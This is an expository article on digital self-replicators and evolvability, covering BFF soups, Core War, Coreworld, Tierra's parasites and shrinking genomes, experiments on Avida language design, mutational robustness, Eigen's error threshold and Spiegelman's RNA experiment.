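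### The 2026 reassessment

Two years later, a group including Agüera y Arcas and Luca Versari, who both co-wrote the first paper, re-examined this conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a detector that can recognize a single replicator before it spreads.

The detector places a program in the first half of a string, fills the second half with random bytes, and runs the string. It then moves the contents of the second half to the first, adds new random bytes, and runs the string again. It does this five times in each of nine separate trials. A true replicator should still be present at the end, whatever random bytes it was paired with.

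The detector then compares the nine final strings. In the first half, it counts positions where at least three strings match the original program. In the second half, it counts positions where at least three strings agree with each other. The lower count is the score, and the detector classes a program as a replicator if it scores at least 48 out of 64. The threshold is below 64 because some replicators leave unused bytes uncopied. Knierim and colleagues call 48 somewhat arbitrary, but thresholds from about 20 upwards gave similar results. The detector misses programs that copy themselves to a shifted position.

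In the soup, the first replicator appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions. Since each interaction can change two programs, this amounts to testing 5 million programs. Knierim and colleagues compared this with random processes in which programs never interact. In one, they generated entirely new programs each time. In the other, a random walk, each byte had a small chance of being replaced at every step. They also varied how likely each byte value was:

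| How likely each byte value was | New programs each time | 1 in 50 bytes replaced | 1 in 200 bytes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 29 million | 200 million | 950 million |
| As often as the soup writes them shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million | 10 million | 35 million |
| Half instructions, half other values | 450,000 | 2.1 million | 7.9 million |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 | 520,000 | 1.9 million |

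The figures are averages of how many programs were tested for each replicator found. Uniform sampling needed about six times as many programs as the soup. The best tuned distribution needed 94,000, about one fiftieth as many as the soup. Knierim and colleagues give a factor of 25, apparently because they compared the 94,000 programs with the number of interactions in the soup. The value 64 helps because setting the two heads exactly one program length apart becomes easier, so that a byte lands in the same position in the copy as in the original.

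Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between BFF programs is "not an unusually powerful search operator". Their results support this, but a random walk did better than the soup only when the researchers had designed its distribution of byte values. Before a takeover, each interaction in the soup changed between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50 bytes. A random walk with a similar rate of change and equally likely values needed 40 to 90 times as many programs as the soup, and one that used the soup's own mix of bytes needed two to four times as many. The designed distributions gave the search a small amount of outside guidance, because making half the bytes instructions requires knowing which values are instructions, and adding 64 requires knowing how the copying works.

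A better mix of bytes has to arise within the soup itself. Something similar happens in Amoeba, an older system that also starts with random code. Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017) found in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* that some instructions first become more common than others. Short blocks of code then spread through the memory, and some eventually combine into replicators.

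### Appearing and spreading

To test whether BFF also assembles its replicators from smaller pieces, Knierim and colleagues blocked what they call mergers. A merger occurs when a program copies a run of at least two neighbouring bytes that had not been copied together before. Since later mergers can include the results of earlier ones, the mergers form a family tree. A merger's depth is its level in this tree, and its width is the number of distinct parent strings that contributed to it. Knierim and colleagues cancelled any interaction that produced a merger beyond a chosen depth or width, and restored both programs.

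Replicators still appeared under almost every limit, and only somewhat more slowly when the limit was as low as 2. The strictest setting allowed no copying, so programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one. Even then, 40% of the runs produced a replicator when Knierim and colleagues extended them to 50 million epochs. But with blocking in place, no replicator took over the soup. The limits prevented replicators from spreading, whereas earlier work had suggested that they prevented replicators from emerging.

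Whether a replicator appears depends on how common replicators are among possible programs and how many programs a process tries. The programs don't need to interact until a replicator spreads, which it does by writing itself over other programs. Those programs can destroy it first. When two programs are joined into one string, the replicator is in the second half about half the time, where its partner's code may overwrite it. In the 2024 experiment with handwritten replicators, nearly four in five had failed to take over by the time the run ended.

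Together, the two papers give interaction a smaller role than *Computational Life* did, but still an essential one. Knierim and colleagues still believe that living things benefit greatly from recombining genes, but they no longer consider BFF a good model of it.

### Does easy copying lead to complexity?

Replicators appear readily in languages where copying takes little code. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 epochs. They also tested SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and may then jump elsewhere. The shortest replicator they could write in it took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version. Neither version produced a replicator from random programs, even after billions of executions, although handwritten ones often spread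 through the soup. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect that the length of the shortest replicator matters a great deal but is not the only factor.

Simple replicators can also get in the way of anything more complex. In Walter Fontana's experiments of 1990, mathematical functions acted on each other, and the population often converged on the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. When given a copy of itself, it returns another copy. In Coreworld, a system from the same period, replicators of two instructions often took over. When its designers introduced a more complex replicator, it went extinct because of errors in its own copying.

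Some replicators also improved. The one-byte Forth replicator became part of programs that copied all 64 bytes. On an emulated Z80, a real microprocessor, early replicators copied themselves through the processor's stack, and better ones that used its instructions for copying blocks of memory usually replaced them. These improvements were all in copying. High-order entropy would not reveal much else, since a soup full of copies of one meaningless string would also score high.

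Experiments in Avida separate replication from evolvability more directly. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) examined 170 replicators and found that most could evolve to some degree, but that some improved much more than others. C G and colleagues then tested all 914 of the shortest replicators. They evolved ten populations from each, in an environment that gave programs extra running time for computing any of nine logical functions.

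The 914 replicators fall into two classes, which C G and colleagues call fg and hc after the letters that stand for some of their instructions. They differ in how they return to the copying step, and no series of single-instruction changes leads from one class to the other through working programs of the same length. The fg replicators evolved longer genomes and new logical functions. The hc replicators, about a quarter of the total, mostly became faster at copying without gaining any functions. (The results section reports that none did, whereas the discussion claims this only for most populations.)

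The ease of replication is therefore little reason to expect complexity. As with von Neumann's machine D, additional code tends to spread only if it leaves the copying intact and the environment rewards it. The BFF soup rewarded code only for leaving more copies.

Which replicator comes first can also matter. C G and colleagues put ten copies of each of the 914 into one population and repeated the contest 200 times. One of three fg programs, the fastest copiers of all, became the ancestor of the final population in 131 contests. These programs were also among those that could evolve further. C G and colleagues point out that if they had not been, the winner would have limited the evolution of everything that descended from it.

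## Why does machine code break under mutation, and can it be redesigned?

A self-replicator can evolve only if some of its altered copies still work, and how many do depends largely on the language it is written in. Ordinary machine code, the instructions that a processor executes directly, is usually considered easy to break by altering it. One of the first attempts to evolve code of this kind developed from a game.

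### Core War

In 1984, A. K. Dewdney introduced Core War, a game in which players write competing programs in Redcode, a simplified assembly language (the readable form of machine code). Two programs share a circular memory of 8,000 addresses, and a simulator executes one instruction from each in turn. A program loses when it reaches an address whose contents cannot run, such as an empty one. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the memory does not distinguish code from data, so a program can read, overwrite or execute anything in it, including its opponent and itself.

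Redcode counts addresses from the instruction that uses them. The shortest self-copying program, Imp, is the single instruction MOV 0 1. It copies the contents of its own address (0 places ahead) to the next one (1 place ahead). The simulator then moves on to the next address and finds the copy there:

| | Address 1 | Address 2 | Address 3 | Address 4 | Next to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | MOV 0 1 | empty | empty | empty | 1 |
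| Step 1 | MOV 0 1 | MOV 0 1 | empty | empty | 2 |
| Step 2 | MOV 0 1 | MOV 0 1 | MOV 0 1 | empty | 3 |

Imp continues like this around the whole memory. According to Esolang, a wiki about unusual programming languages, Imp always overwrites its enemies with executable instructions, so they tend to become Imps instead of halting.

Core War has no mutation, but if it did, changing either number in Imp's single instruction, MOV 0 1, to any of the 7,999 other possible values would be fatal in an otherwise empty memory. MOV 0 2 puts the copy two places ahead, but the simulator next runs the address one place ahead, which is empty. MOV 5 1 copies an empty address into the one that runs next.

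Longer programs also break easily. Kumar and colleagues report that most attempts to evolve Core War programs by genetic programming worked only in small memories. This is one reason they used a language model to write the mutations.

### Coreworld

*Core-Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989) turned the game into an evolutionary experiment called Coreworld, with a circular memory of 3,584 addresses and random mutation. Whenever a MOV instruction copied something, the copy had a chance of changing into any of Redcode's ten instructions, with random operands (the numbers an instruction acts on). The published settings put this chance at 5%, so about a third of the copies of an eight-instruction program would contain an error.

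They also made computing time a local resource. No single address held enough to execute an instruction, so an instruction could run only if its neighbourhood held enough in total. The supply refilled slowly in "deserts" and quickly in "jungles". Up to 220 pointers, each marking an instruction due to run, could be active at once. New pointers occasionally appeared at random to keep the system going.

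Some runs began with random instructions and one active pointer. Others also contained MICE, an eight-instruction self-replicator that had beaten 30 other programs in the first Core War tournament, as Dewdney reports in *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory*.

Deserts produced little besides simple loops. Jungles seeded with MICE went through four stages, provided instructions could reach addresses far enough away:

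1. MICE copied itself, with more and more errors.
2. Some damaged copies became loops that copied a single instruction over and over.
3. These loops filled stretches of memory with identical instructions, then gradually broke down.
4. The new mixture of instructions began to interact, and sometimes a cooperative structure took over.

The most successful structures consisted mainly of MOV and SPL, an instruction that creates an additional pointer. The MOVs copied both instructions, and the SPLs kept supplying both with pointers. In one run, after about 100,000 generations, the memory held more than 800 copies of each. Other runs collapsed. One filled most of the memory with 2,859 copies of a comparison instruction, and another ended with 1,323 addition instructions and only 78 active pointers. Such collapses usually followed the near extinction of MOV, which did all the copying and caused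 all the copying errors.

Rasmussen and colleagues did not claim that this was open-ended evolution. The system stopped after three transitions, and they had partly designed the first by adding MICE. They blamed the brittleness of the more sophisticated structures and the small number of basic instructions. Once the system had found a stable combination of instructions, it could add few others without destroying that stability. The system's single dimension was also a problem, because two structures could not pass without altering each other.

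The MOV and SPL mixtures survived the noise that killed off MICE and other handwritten programs because the exact order of their instructions hardly mattered. But they did not reproduce that order, so they had no detailed genome in which selection could accumulate improvements.

### How large is an instruction set?

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, called ordinary machine languages brittle, meaning that working programs make up virtually none of the possible ones. He traced much of the problem to operands. Redcode seems to have only ten instructions, but most take one or two operands, and each operand combines a number with one of four ways of interpreting it. Counting every combination as a separate instruction, Ray arrived at about 10¹¹. (With two operands per instruction and 8,000 possible numbers, the total is 10 × (4 × 8,000)², or about 10¹⁰, so his figure must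 assume a larger range of numbers.)

For his own system, Tierra, Ray designed a language with 32 instructions and no numeric operands. Instructions act on registers, small stores inside the virtual processor. A program that needs the number 4 has to make it, for example by flipping the lowest bit of a register that holds zero, which gives 1, and then shifting the bits left twice. Ray wanted the instruction set to be about as small as the genetic code, in which 64 codons (three-letter units of DNA) specify 20 amino acids.

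Tierra's instructions have no operands, so a mutation can't leave an instruction with an operand that makes no sense for it. The search is also much smaller. If one particular replacement would improve a program, a random change at the right position finds it one time in 31 in Tierra, compared with roughly one in 10¹¹ in Redcode by Ray's count.

### Jumping to a pattern

Programs without numeric operands still need a way to jump. Ray's solution in Tierra was template addressing. Two instructions, NOP-0 and NOP-1, do nothing when run, but a sequence of them can serve as a label. A jump followed by NOP-0 NOP-0 searches in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, NOP-1 NOP-1, and execution continues after it. Ray took the idea from proteins, which find each other by complementary shapes rather than by coordinates.

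The advantage shows when a mutation inserts an extra instruction into a simple copying loop. Suppose the new instruction does no harm itself:

| Line | Numeric jump, before | Numeric jump, after | Template, before | Template, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | copy | copy | NOP-1 | NOP-1 |
| 2 | advance | *extra* | NOP-1 | NOP-1 |
| 3 | jump back 2 | advance | copy | copy |
| 4 | | jump back 2 | advance | *extra* |
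| 5 | | | jump | advance |
| 6 | | | NOP-0 | jump |
| 7 | | | NOP-0 | NOP-0 |
| 8 | | | | NOP-0 |
| Jump leads to | copy | *extra* | copy | copy |

The numeric jump now lands one line too late, so the loop advances without copying anything, but the template jump still reaches the copy instruction.

A mutation in the pattern itself can still break the loop. If the search finds no match within range, Tierra ignores the jump and the program continues with the next instruction. Newer tag-based systems tolerate such mutations better because a jump goes to the label that matches best, even if the match is imperfect.

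Programs evolved in Tierra, but that alone doesn't show which of Ray's changes mattered, because he had also given each program a block of memory that no other program could write to. Coreworld lacked this protection.

### Comparing languages

In *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages*, Ofria, Adami and Collier (2002) separated the effects of the language from those of unprotected memory by running a version of Redcode in Avida, where every program has its own protected memory. With this protection, populations no longer died out, but they still did not adapt. More than 99.7% of mutations in code that ran were harmful, and nearly all the others had no effect. The team ran 100 populations for at least 2,000 generations and found no beneficial mutations after the first 70 generations.

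They then compared five versions of Avida's own language, which has no numeric operands. For each version, they evolved 100 populations of 3,600 programs and gave extra running time to programs that computed logical functions.

| Version | Instructions | What was different | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28 | complementary templates | most runs lost the ability to adjust genome length |
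| Direct matching | 28 | a pattern matches an identical one | fewer runs lost this ability |
| No templates | 27 | jump distances come from a register | genome length rarely changed, and programs adapted poorly |
| Length instruction | 29 | one instruction returns the genome's length | length changed easily, with faster early progress |
| Long | 84 | many variants of the same instructions | fitness lagged behind |

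The ability to change length matters because new functions usually need extra code. The original standard program measures its length by searching for a pattern at its end. In many runs, a mutation caused the search to find the copying loop instead, and the program doubled the distance to the loop, which happened to give the right length. This works if, for example, the loop starts 20 instructions into a 40-instruction genome, and selection favours it because it takes fewer instructions. But if a later mutation inserts an instruction near the end, the genome has 41 instructions and the program still calculates 40.

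With standard templates, about 45% of runs got stuck in this way within 2,000 updates (Avida's unit of time), compared with 3% under direct matching. When Ofria and colleagues excluded these runs, the average final fitness was 75 for the standard language and 63 for direct matching, a difference that was not statistically significant. So Ray's complementary patterns, which he had borrowed from molecules, had no clear advantage over identical ones and made runs more likely to get stuck early.

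The comparison is weaker evidence for templates themselves. The version without templates needed a different starting program, with its length written into the code, so its poor results may be due as much to the fixed genome length as to the way it jumped.

In *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, Bryson and Ofria (2013) extended this work to other parts of Avida's virtual processor. They varied six kinds of feature and tested each design in seven environments. Some changes brought significant improvements in several environments and some did harm, but most had no systematic effect. Many details of a language's design therefore seem to matter little once the language is reasonably evolvable.

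Ray's *Evolvability and the Language* (1996) compares four very similar languages, two of which allowed programs to shrink much more than the others did. Evolution made sudden jumps in those two languages but was gradual throughout in the others. Ofria and colleagues note that Ray had only a case study of each language. Ray concluded that there was no theory an engineer could use to predict which language would evolve well.

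A language that evolves well can be inconvenient for people. In Tierra's documentation, Ray calls his first virtual computer very poorly designed except for the features that make it evolvable. A third of its instructions only moved values on and off a stack, and programs had no input or output.

### Neutral mutations

Mutational robustness is the share of mutations that leave a program working. Ofria and colleagues calculated it by making every possible single change to a genome:

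robustness = N / ((D − 1) × ℓ)

Here N is the number of harmless changes, D is the number of instructions in the language, and ℓ is the genome length. A genome of 100 instructions in the standard language has 27 × 100 = 2,700 possible single changes.

The handwritten program that started most of these runs had a robustness of only 0.005, so 99.5% of changes harmed it. This is almost as bad as Redcode, although the figures are not exactly comparable because the Redcode figure leaves out code that never runs. Unlike Redcode programs, Avida's programs could evolve to become more robust.

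Most harmless mutations are neutral, meaning they don't affect fitness. They can still help evolution, because a population that accumulates them spreads out over many genomes, each with its own set of possible next steps. A change that would be useless in the original program may be useful after two or three neutral ones.

However, high robustness can mean that a genome is full of junk, because code that does nothing tolerates any change. A program that turns some of this junk into a useful function without changing its length becomes less robust. The populations with the length instruction used it to remove junk, which lowered their robustness even though they had progressed faster at first.

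When copying errors are common, a robust program can also outcompete one that copies itself faster. In a hypothetical example, two programs each have 100 instructions. In a given time, the first makes 10 copies, but only 5% of mutations leave it working. The second makes 8 copies, and 50% of mutations leave it working. With one copying error per thousand instructions, the first produces about 9.1 working copies and the second 7.6. With one error per hundred, the first produces only 3.8 and the second 4.8, so the slower program wins. Claus Wilke and colleagues studied this effect in digital organisms and named it "survival of the flattest" in 2001. A flat region is one where a genome's neighbours do about as well as the genome itself.

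### How brittle is ordinary software?

In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) found that, on average, 36.8% of randomly edited programs still passed all their tests. Ray's claim about brittleness suggests that such edits should nearly always break normal programs. They tested 22 programs, including the search tool grep, the compression program bzip2 and four short sorting programs. They copied, deleted or swapped statements in the source code or lines of assembly code. They changed only code that the tests executed, and if several edits compiled to the same program, they counted them once.

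Poor tests partly explain why so many edits pass. The tests for one image library, tiff, reached only 15% of its statements, and 90% of the assembly edits passed. But on average, about 27% of edits still passed for the sorting programs, whose tests reached every instruction, and about 30% passed for a group of programs with thousands of tests each. Schulte and colleagues also examined 35 edited versions of a sorting program by hand and found that all of them sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spaces they printed, and ten had changed internal values that never affected the result.

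These results do not directly contradict Ray. He was describing the share of all possible programs that work, whereas Schulte and colleagues looked at the close neighbours of programs that already worked. Working programs can be extremely rare and still have many working neighbours.

Their edits were also gentler than Coreworld's mutations. They only rearranged statements that a programmer or compiler had already written with sensible operands, and introduced no new numbers. Even in the assembly code, jumps refer to named labels, which the assembler turns into numeric addresses after the edit, so an inserted line cannot misdirect a jump, for much the same reason as in Tierra. Random changes to the finished machine code would be a harsher test.

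A mutated program that passes the tests may still be slower than the original, or fail on an input that no test includes. Being slower can be enough for a self-replicator to be outcompeted, so a mutation that counts as neutral in this study might be harmful in Avida.

Still, neutral edits can accumulate. Schulte and colleagues started with a sorting program of 175 assembly lines and made 250 successive edits, keeping only those that passed the tests. The resulting programs were more robust than the original. Part of the gain came from useless extra instructions, but robustness still rose slightly when the programs were not allowed to grow.

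Some neutral edits fixed bugs. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs. For each program, they made 5,000 edited versions that passed the existing tests, then checked those versions with a separate test for each bug. For 12 of the 55 bugs, at least one version passed the new test. Most of these repairs worked around the bug by changing code elsewhere. The successes mainly involved small changes, such as deleting a faulty statement or correcting a constant. No version repaired a bug in which the program called the wrong function, because that required finding the right function, with exactly the right parameters, elsewhere in the program.

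## What evolved in Tierra, and why did its programs shrink?

Ray's language allowed programs in Tierra to evolve, but what evolved depended just as much on how the system allocated memory and processor time. Ray, an ecologist by training, treated memory as the programs' living space and processor time as their energy. Fitness was entirely implicit. A program left more descendants if it copied itself quickly, stayed in memory longer, or used another program's processor.

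### Memory, time and death

Tierra's memory, which Ray called the soup, usually held about 60,000 instructions. Each program had its own virtual processor and a protected block of the soup, which other programs could read or execute but not overwrite. A program could also request a second block for its offspring, but it could no longer write there once the offspring split off and received its own processor.

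Two queues, the slicer and the reaper, controlled the programs. The slicer cycled through the programs, letting each execute a few instructions per turn. When the soup was about 80% full, the reaper began removing programs from the top of its queue. New programs joined at the bottom, so the risk of death generally rose with age. Programs that executed failing instructions moved up the queue faster. A dead program lost its processor and its claim to the memory, but its code stayed in the soup.

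Ray introduced errors in three ways:

- Bits flipped at random anywhere in the soup, about once for every 10,000 instructions that the system executed.
- Bits flipped during copying, about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.
- Instructions occasionally gave slightly wrong results, such as adding two or zero instead of one.

None of these errors inserted or deleted an instruction directly. A genome's length changed only when an altered program measured or copied itself wrongly. Once parasites had evolved, their inaccurate copying also moved pieces of code between programs. Evolution could then continue even without the three built-in kinds of error.

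### The ancestor

Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions. According to *The Tierran Ancestor*, he had originally written it for debugging the system, and its only function was to replicate. Of its instructions, 48 are no-operations, which form twelve labels of four instructions each. The program works as follows:

1. It finds the label 1111, which marks its beginning, and the label 1110, which marks its end.
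2. It subtracts one address from the other to calculate its length.
3. It requests a block of that length for its offspring.
4. It calls its copy routine, which has the label 1100. This is a loop that copies one instruction, lowers a counter by one, checks whether the counter has reached zero, and moves on to the next instruction.
5. When the counter reaches zero, it executes an instruction that splits the offspring off. It then goes back to step 3 without measuring itself again.

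The first copy takes 839 processor steps, and each later one takes 813. After about 400,000 steps, the soup contains about 375 of these programs and the reaper starts removing them.

### Parasites and resistant hosts

The labels for the copy routine (1100) and the end of the program (1110) differ only in the third digit. If a mutation flips that digit in the copy routine's label, the program treats the label as its end. It then calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, which do not include the copy routine.

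The 45-instruction offspring is a parasite that cannot replicate alone. But when it calls the missing routine, the search for the label continues beyond its own block, usually for 200 to 400 instructions. If there is a complete program, or host, within that distance, the parasite's processor runs the host's copy routine. The processor's registers still hold the parasite's address and length, so the routine copies the parasite.

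Running the host's copy routine takes no processor time from the host. Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), an article from Ray's university, compares the parasite to someone reading a newspaper over another person's shoulder. The parasite still competes with its host for space and has less code to copy. As hosts become scarce, more parasites fail to find a copy routine, and these failures move them up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recover, so the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

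Similar parasites appear among molecules. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* describes an experiment in which the host RNA carries a gene for part of the enzyme that copies it. Parasitic RNAs that lack an intact copy of the gene arise spontaneously, and the host's enzyme copies them too.

In Tierra, some programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance to parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, it multiplied a little and then died out, whereas the same parasite coexisted with the ancestor indefinitely. Resistant programs dominated some runs for long periods, but 51-instruction parasites occasionally overcame the resistance. Ray (1994), in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System*, explains that parasites can do this by measuring themselves again before each copy.

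### Taking over a processor

Some hosts went beyond resistance and used the parasites' processors to copy themselves. One such hyperparasite had 80 instructions and differed from the ancestor in 19 of them. Two changes made the difference:

- Its copy routine does not return to the program that called it. It jumps straight to the hyperparasite's own replication loop.
- It measures itself again after every copy, which loads its address and length into the registers of whichever processor is running the code.

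A parasite that calls this routine gets one copy of itself. Its processor then continues through the hyperparasite's code, which replaces the parasite's address and length with the hyperparasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor copies the hyperparasite.

Hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of closely related programs. Among these, Ray found programs of 61 instructions that could replicate only in groups. To measure itself again, such a program jumps to a label at the end of its genome instead of the beginning. If a similar program lies just before it in memory, the jump lands at the end of that neighbour, and the processor continues into the beginning of the original program. Ray thinks the advantage was a shorter genome. These programs had cut their labels from four instructions to three, which left only eight possible labels, and relying on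 neighbours helped them manage with so few.

Cheaters then evolved, including one with only 27 instructions. A cheater sits between two cooperating programs and intercepts the processor as it moves from one to the other. It loads its own address and length into the registers before passing the processor on, so the next program copies the cheater.

This sequence took about a billion processor steps. Ray had not programmed any of these strategies, but his design made them possible by letting programs execute each other's code and search for labels outside their own blocks. The 45-instruction parasite was only one bit away from the ancestor because of the labels he happened to choose.

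### The 22-instruction replicator

Complete replicators shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22 in an environment that favoured short programs. Ray reports that this happened overnight, in a little over 1,500 generations. The smallest one needed 146 steps for its first copy, so with the same processor time it reproduced 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor.

Most of the instructions the 22-instruction program lost were in its labels. It has five no-operations, compared with the ancestor's 48, because each of its labels is a single instruction. Its code for replicating is also more compact. Before copying, the program saves the address of its beginning, and when the copy is complete, a return instruction takes it back there. The instruction that splits off the offspring comes just after the beginning. It fails the first time, when there is no offspring yet, but works after each copy.

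The copying loop also improved, taking six steps to copy each instruction instead of the ancestor's ten. The ancestor's loop runs through a label of four no-operations on every pass.

Other runs got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions, even when Ray continued them for much longer. He concluded that they had reached local optima, where no easily available change improves a program even though better programs exist. Programs shrank fastest when copying errors affected about one individual in four per generation. At higher rates, populations sometimes died out.

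### When brevity wins

Tierra gives each program processor time in proportion to its length raised to a power, a setting called the slicer power. With a power of 0, every program gets the same number of steps per turn. With a power of 1, a program twice as long gets twice as many steps.

Suppose two programs have 40 and 80 instructions, and both need ten steps to copy each instruction. The short program copies itself in 400 steps and the long one in 800, ignoring the few steps they spend measuring themselves.

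| Slicer power | Steps per turn, short program | Steps per turn, long program | Turns per copy, short program | Turns per copy, long program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 160 | 10 | 5 |

With equal time, the short program replicates twice as fast. With proportional time, length makes no difference, and with a power of 2 the long program replicates twice as fast. In general, for a program of length ℓ that needs *c* steps per instruction copied, with a slicer power of *p*,

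turns per copy ∝ *c*ℓ / ℓ^*p* = *c*ℓ^(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 1, length cancels out and only *c* matters, so a shorter program has an advantage only if it also uses fewer steps per instruction.

The 22-instruction program's gain can therefore be split into two factors. The ancestor takes 839 steps in all to replicate its 80 instructions, or about 10.5 per instruction, while the short program takes 146 steps for 22 instructions, or about 6.6 per instruction. If processor time were proportional to program length, the short program would replicate only about 1.6 times as fast as the ancestor. The remaining factor of 3.6 is the difference in length.

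Even where selection favoured short programs, small differences in length could matter less than wasted steps. In contests without mutation, programs of 79 and 80 instructions coexisted. A program of 93 instructions lost to one of 79 after about 6 million steps. But a program of 89 instructions that needed about 40% more steps than normal to replicate died out in under a million steps.

### The error threshold

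Long genomes have another disadvantage, which does not depend on how the system shares out time. Ofria, Adami and Collier, in *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution*, give the probability of copying a genome without any errors as

*F* = (1 − *R*)^ℓ

where *R* is the chance of an error in each instruction copied. If *R* is one in a thousand, the highest of Ray's usual copying rates, the results are:

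| Length | Copies without errors |
|---|---|
| 22 | 98% |
| 80 | 92% |
| 800 | 45% |
| 1,400 | 25% |

The chemist Manfred Eigen showed that this sets a limit on how long a genome can be, known as the error threshold. In the simplest case, all mutants are equally bad and never mutate back. If the original makes σ times as many copies as a mutant does, it can hold its place only if enough of its copies are intact:

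σ(1 − *R*)^ℓ > 1, so ℓ < ln σ / −ln(1 − *R*) ≈ ln σ / *R*

When σ is 2 and *R* is one in a thousand, the limit is about 693 instructions. In a longer genome, copying errors would accumulate faster than selection could remove them.

Eigen's result was a problem for theories of the origin of life. For example, according to *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, an error rate of 1%, which is already optimistic for early molecules, limits a sequence to about 100 letters. *Hypercycle* describes the resulting paradox, in which more accurate copying would require proteins, but a genome long enough to encode them would already need more accurate copying.

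Mutational robustness raises the limit on program length. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* includes it in the formula as λ, the fraction of mutations that are harmless. This is roughly equivalent to multiplying *R* by 1 − λ. If half of all mutations are harmless, the limit in the example doubles to about 1,386 instructions.

Ray saw two populations die out after their programs had grown from about 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. He had not lowered the mutation rate as the genomes grew. In one population, the last few programs that could still replicate produced only sterile offspring. Ray suggested the genomes had "melted". These lengths are close to the limits calculated above, but this may be a coincidence, since the example's values of σ and λ are invented.

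In *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms*, Gupta, LaBar and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of mutation rate more directly in Avida. They evolved 100 populations at each of six rates and found that higher rates led to shorter genomes. In a further experiment, they switched populations between the lowest and highest rates after 100,000 generations. Long genomes began to shrink when the rate rose, and short ones began to grow when it fell.

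### Spiegelman's RNA

More than twenty years before Tierra, molecules in a test tube had shrunk in much the same way. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) took the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, and mixed it with its building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes, they transferred a small sample to a fresh mixture, and repeated this 74 times. They gradually cut the time between transfers to five minutes, which favoured the molecules that the enzyme finished copying first.

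In the test tube, the RNA no longer had to infect anything or build a virus. Infectious RNA stopped appearing after the fourth transfer, and by the last transfer the molecules had lost 83% of their length. The enzyme now made RNA 2.6 times as fast. Because each molecule was also shorter by a factor of about 5.9, the enzyme produced new molecules about 15 times as fast. As in Tierra, having less to copy contributed more to the gain than faster copying did.

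The two experiments differed in what a shrinking genome had to keep. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the enzyme, not the RNA itself, copied Spiegelman's RNA. The RNA could therefore lose its genes, but not the parts that the enzyme recognised. Tierra's 45-instruction parasite could similarly do without a copy routine because its neighbours had one. The 22-instruction program, however, had to keep all the code for copying itself.

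The same RNA system evolved differently when conditions changed. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* describes an experiment with a small amount of ethidium bromide, which partly blocks copying. After 25 transfers, the RNA had acquired three mutations and become more resistant to the chemical.

### Is shrinking a law?

Tierra's programs did not always shrink. When Ray set the slicer to favour long programs, genomes usually grew to the upper hundreds of instructions, and in one run they exceeded 23,000. When the slicer favoured neither long nor short programs, they stayed at around 80 instructions for 178 million to 1.44 billion steps. Then, within one or two million steps, programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over. Shrinking was therefore a response to the conditions Ray had set. Growth doesn't by itself show that the longer programs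 could do anything new.

In Avida, Ofria and colleagues compared ways of allocating processor time. In one test, they moved programs that had evolved in a complex environment to one where every program received the same amount. The programs lost code that was no longer useful and replicated faster as their genomes shrank.

In further experiments, they scaled processor time with length to cancel the advantage of short genomes. They started with a 20-instruction ancestor and ran 100 populations in each of three environments. The first gave extra time only for length, the second also rewarded 10 logical operations, and the third rewarded 78. The more operations an environment rewarded, the longer the genomes became. Since all three environments scaled time with length, this difference must come from the rewards. Programs grow when longer code gains enough processor time to make up for the longer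 copying time and the greater risk of errors.

Growth can also provide material for later improvements. At the lowest mutation rate, Gupta and colleagues found that 87% of new functions had an insertion within the preceding 20 ancestors, compared with 60% that had a deletion. The inserted code was not necessarily useful at first, but later mutations could make it useful.

Programs can also fit more functions into a short genome by using the same code for several purposes. *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* argues that this helps in the short term but slows later adaptation. Gupta and colleagues also found that harmful mutations did more damage in compact genomes, where one instruction often contributed to several functions.

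### New abilities and savings

One of Tierra's most intricate adaptations was loop unrolling, a technique that human programmers also use. Ray found it in a program at the end of a run of 15 billion steps. The ancestor copied one instruction on each pass through its loop, then checked whether it had finished and jumped back. The evolved program copied three instructions per pass, so it needed only a third as many checks and jumps.

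This program had 36 instructions but requested a block of 72. In that run, the slicer gave each program time in proportion to the size of its block, so the program received twice the time it would have received with a block of 36. The larger block also doubled the starting value of its counter, so the loop had to lower the counter by two for every instruction copied. Even with these extra steps, one pass of the loop took 18 steps, or six per instruction copied, compared with ten in the ancestor.

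Ray describes experiments in which he and Kurt Thearling gave the ancestor a second processor, so that each processor copied half of the genome. Its descendants evolved to split the copying among more processors, up to the allowed limit of sixteen. The extra code needed to coordinate the processors made the programs more complex, but splitting the work made them faster.

The main innovations can be sorted by what they achieved:

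| Innovation | What it did | New ability or saving |
|---|---|---|
| 45-instruction parasite | used a neighbour's copy routine | saving |
| Resistant host | stopped parasites from spreading | new ability |
| Hyperparasite | captured a parasite's processor | new ability |
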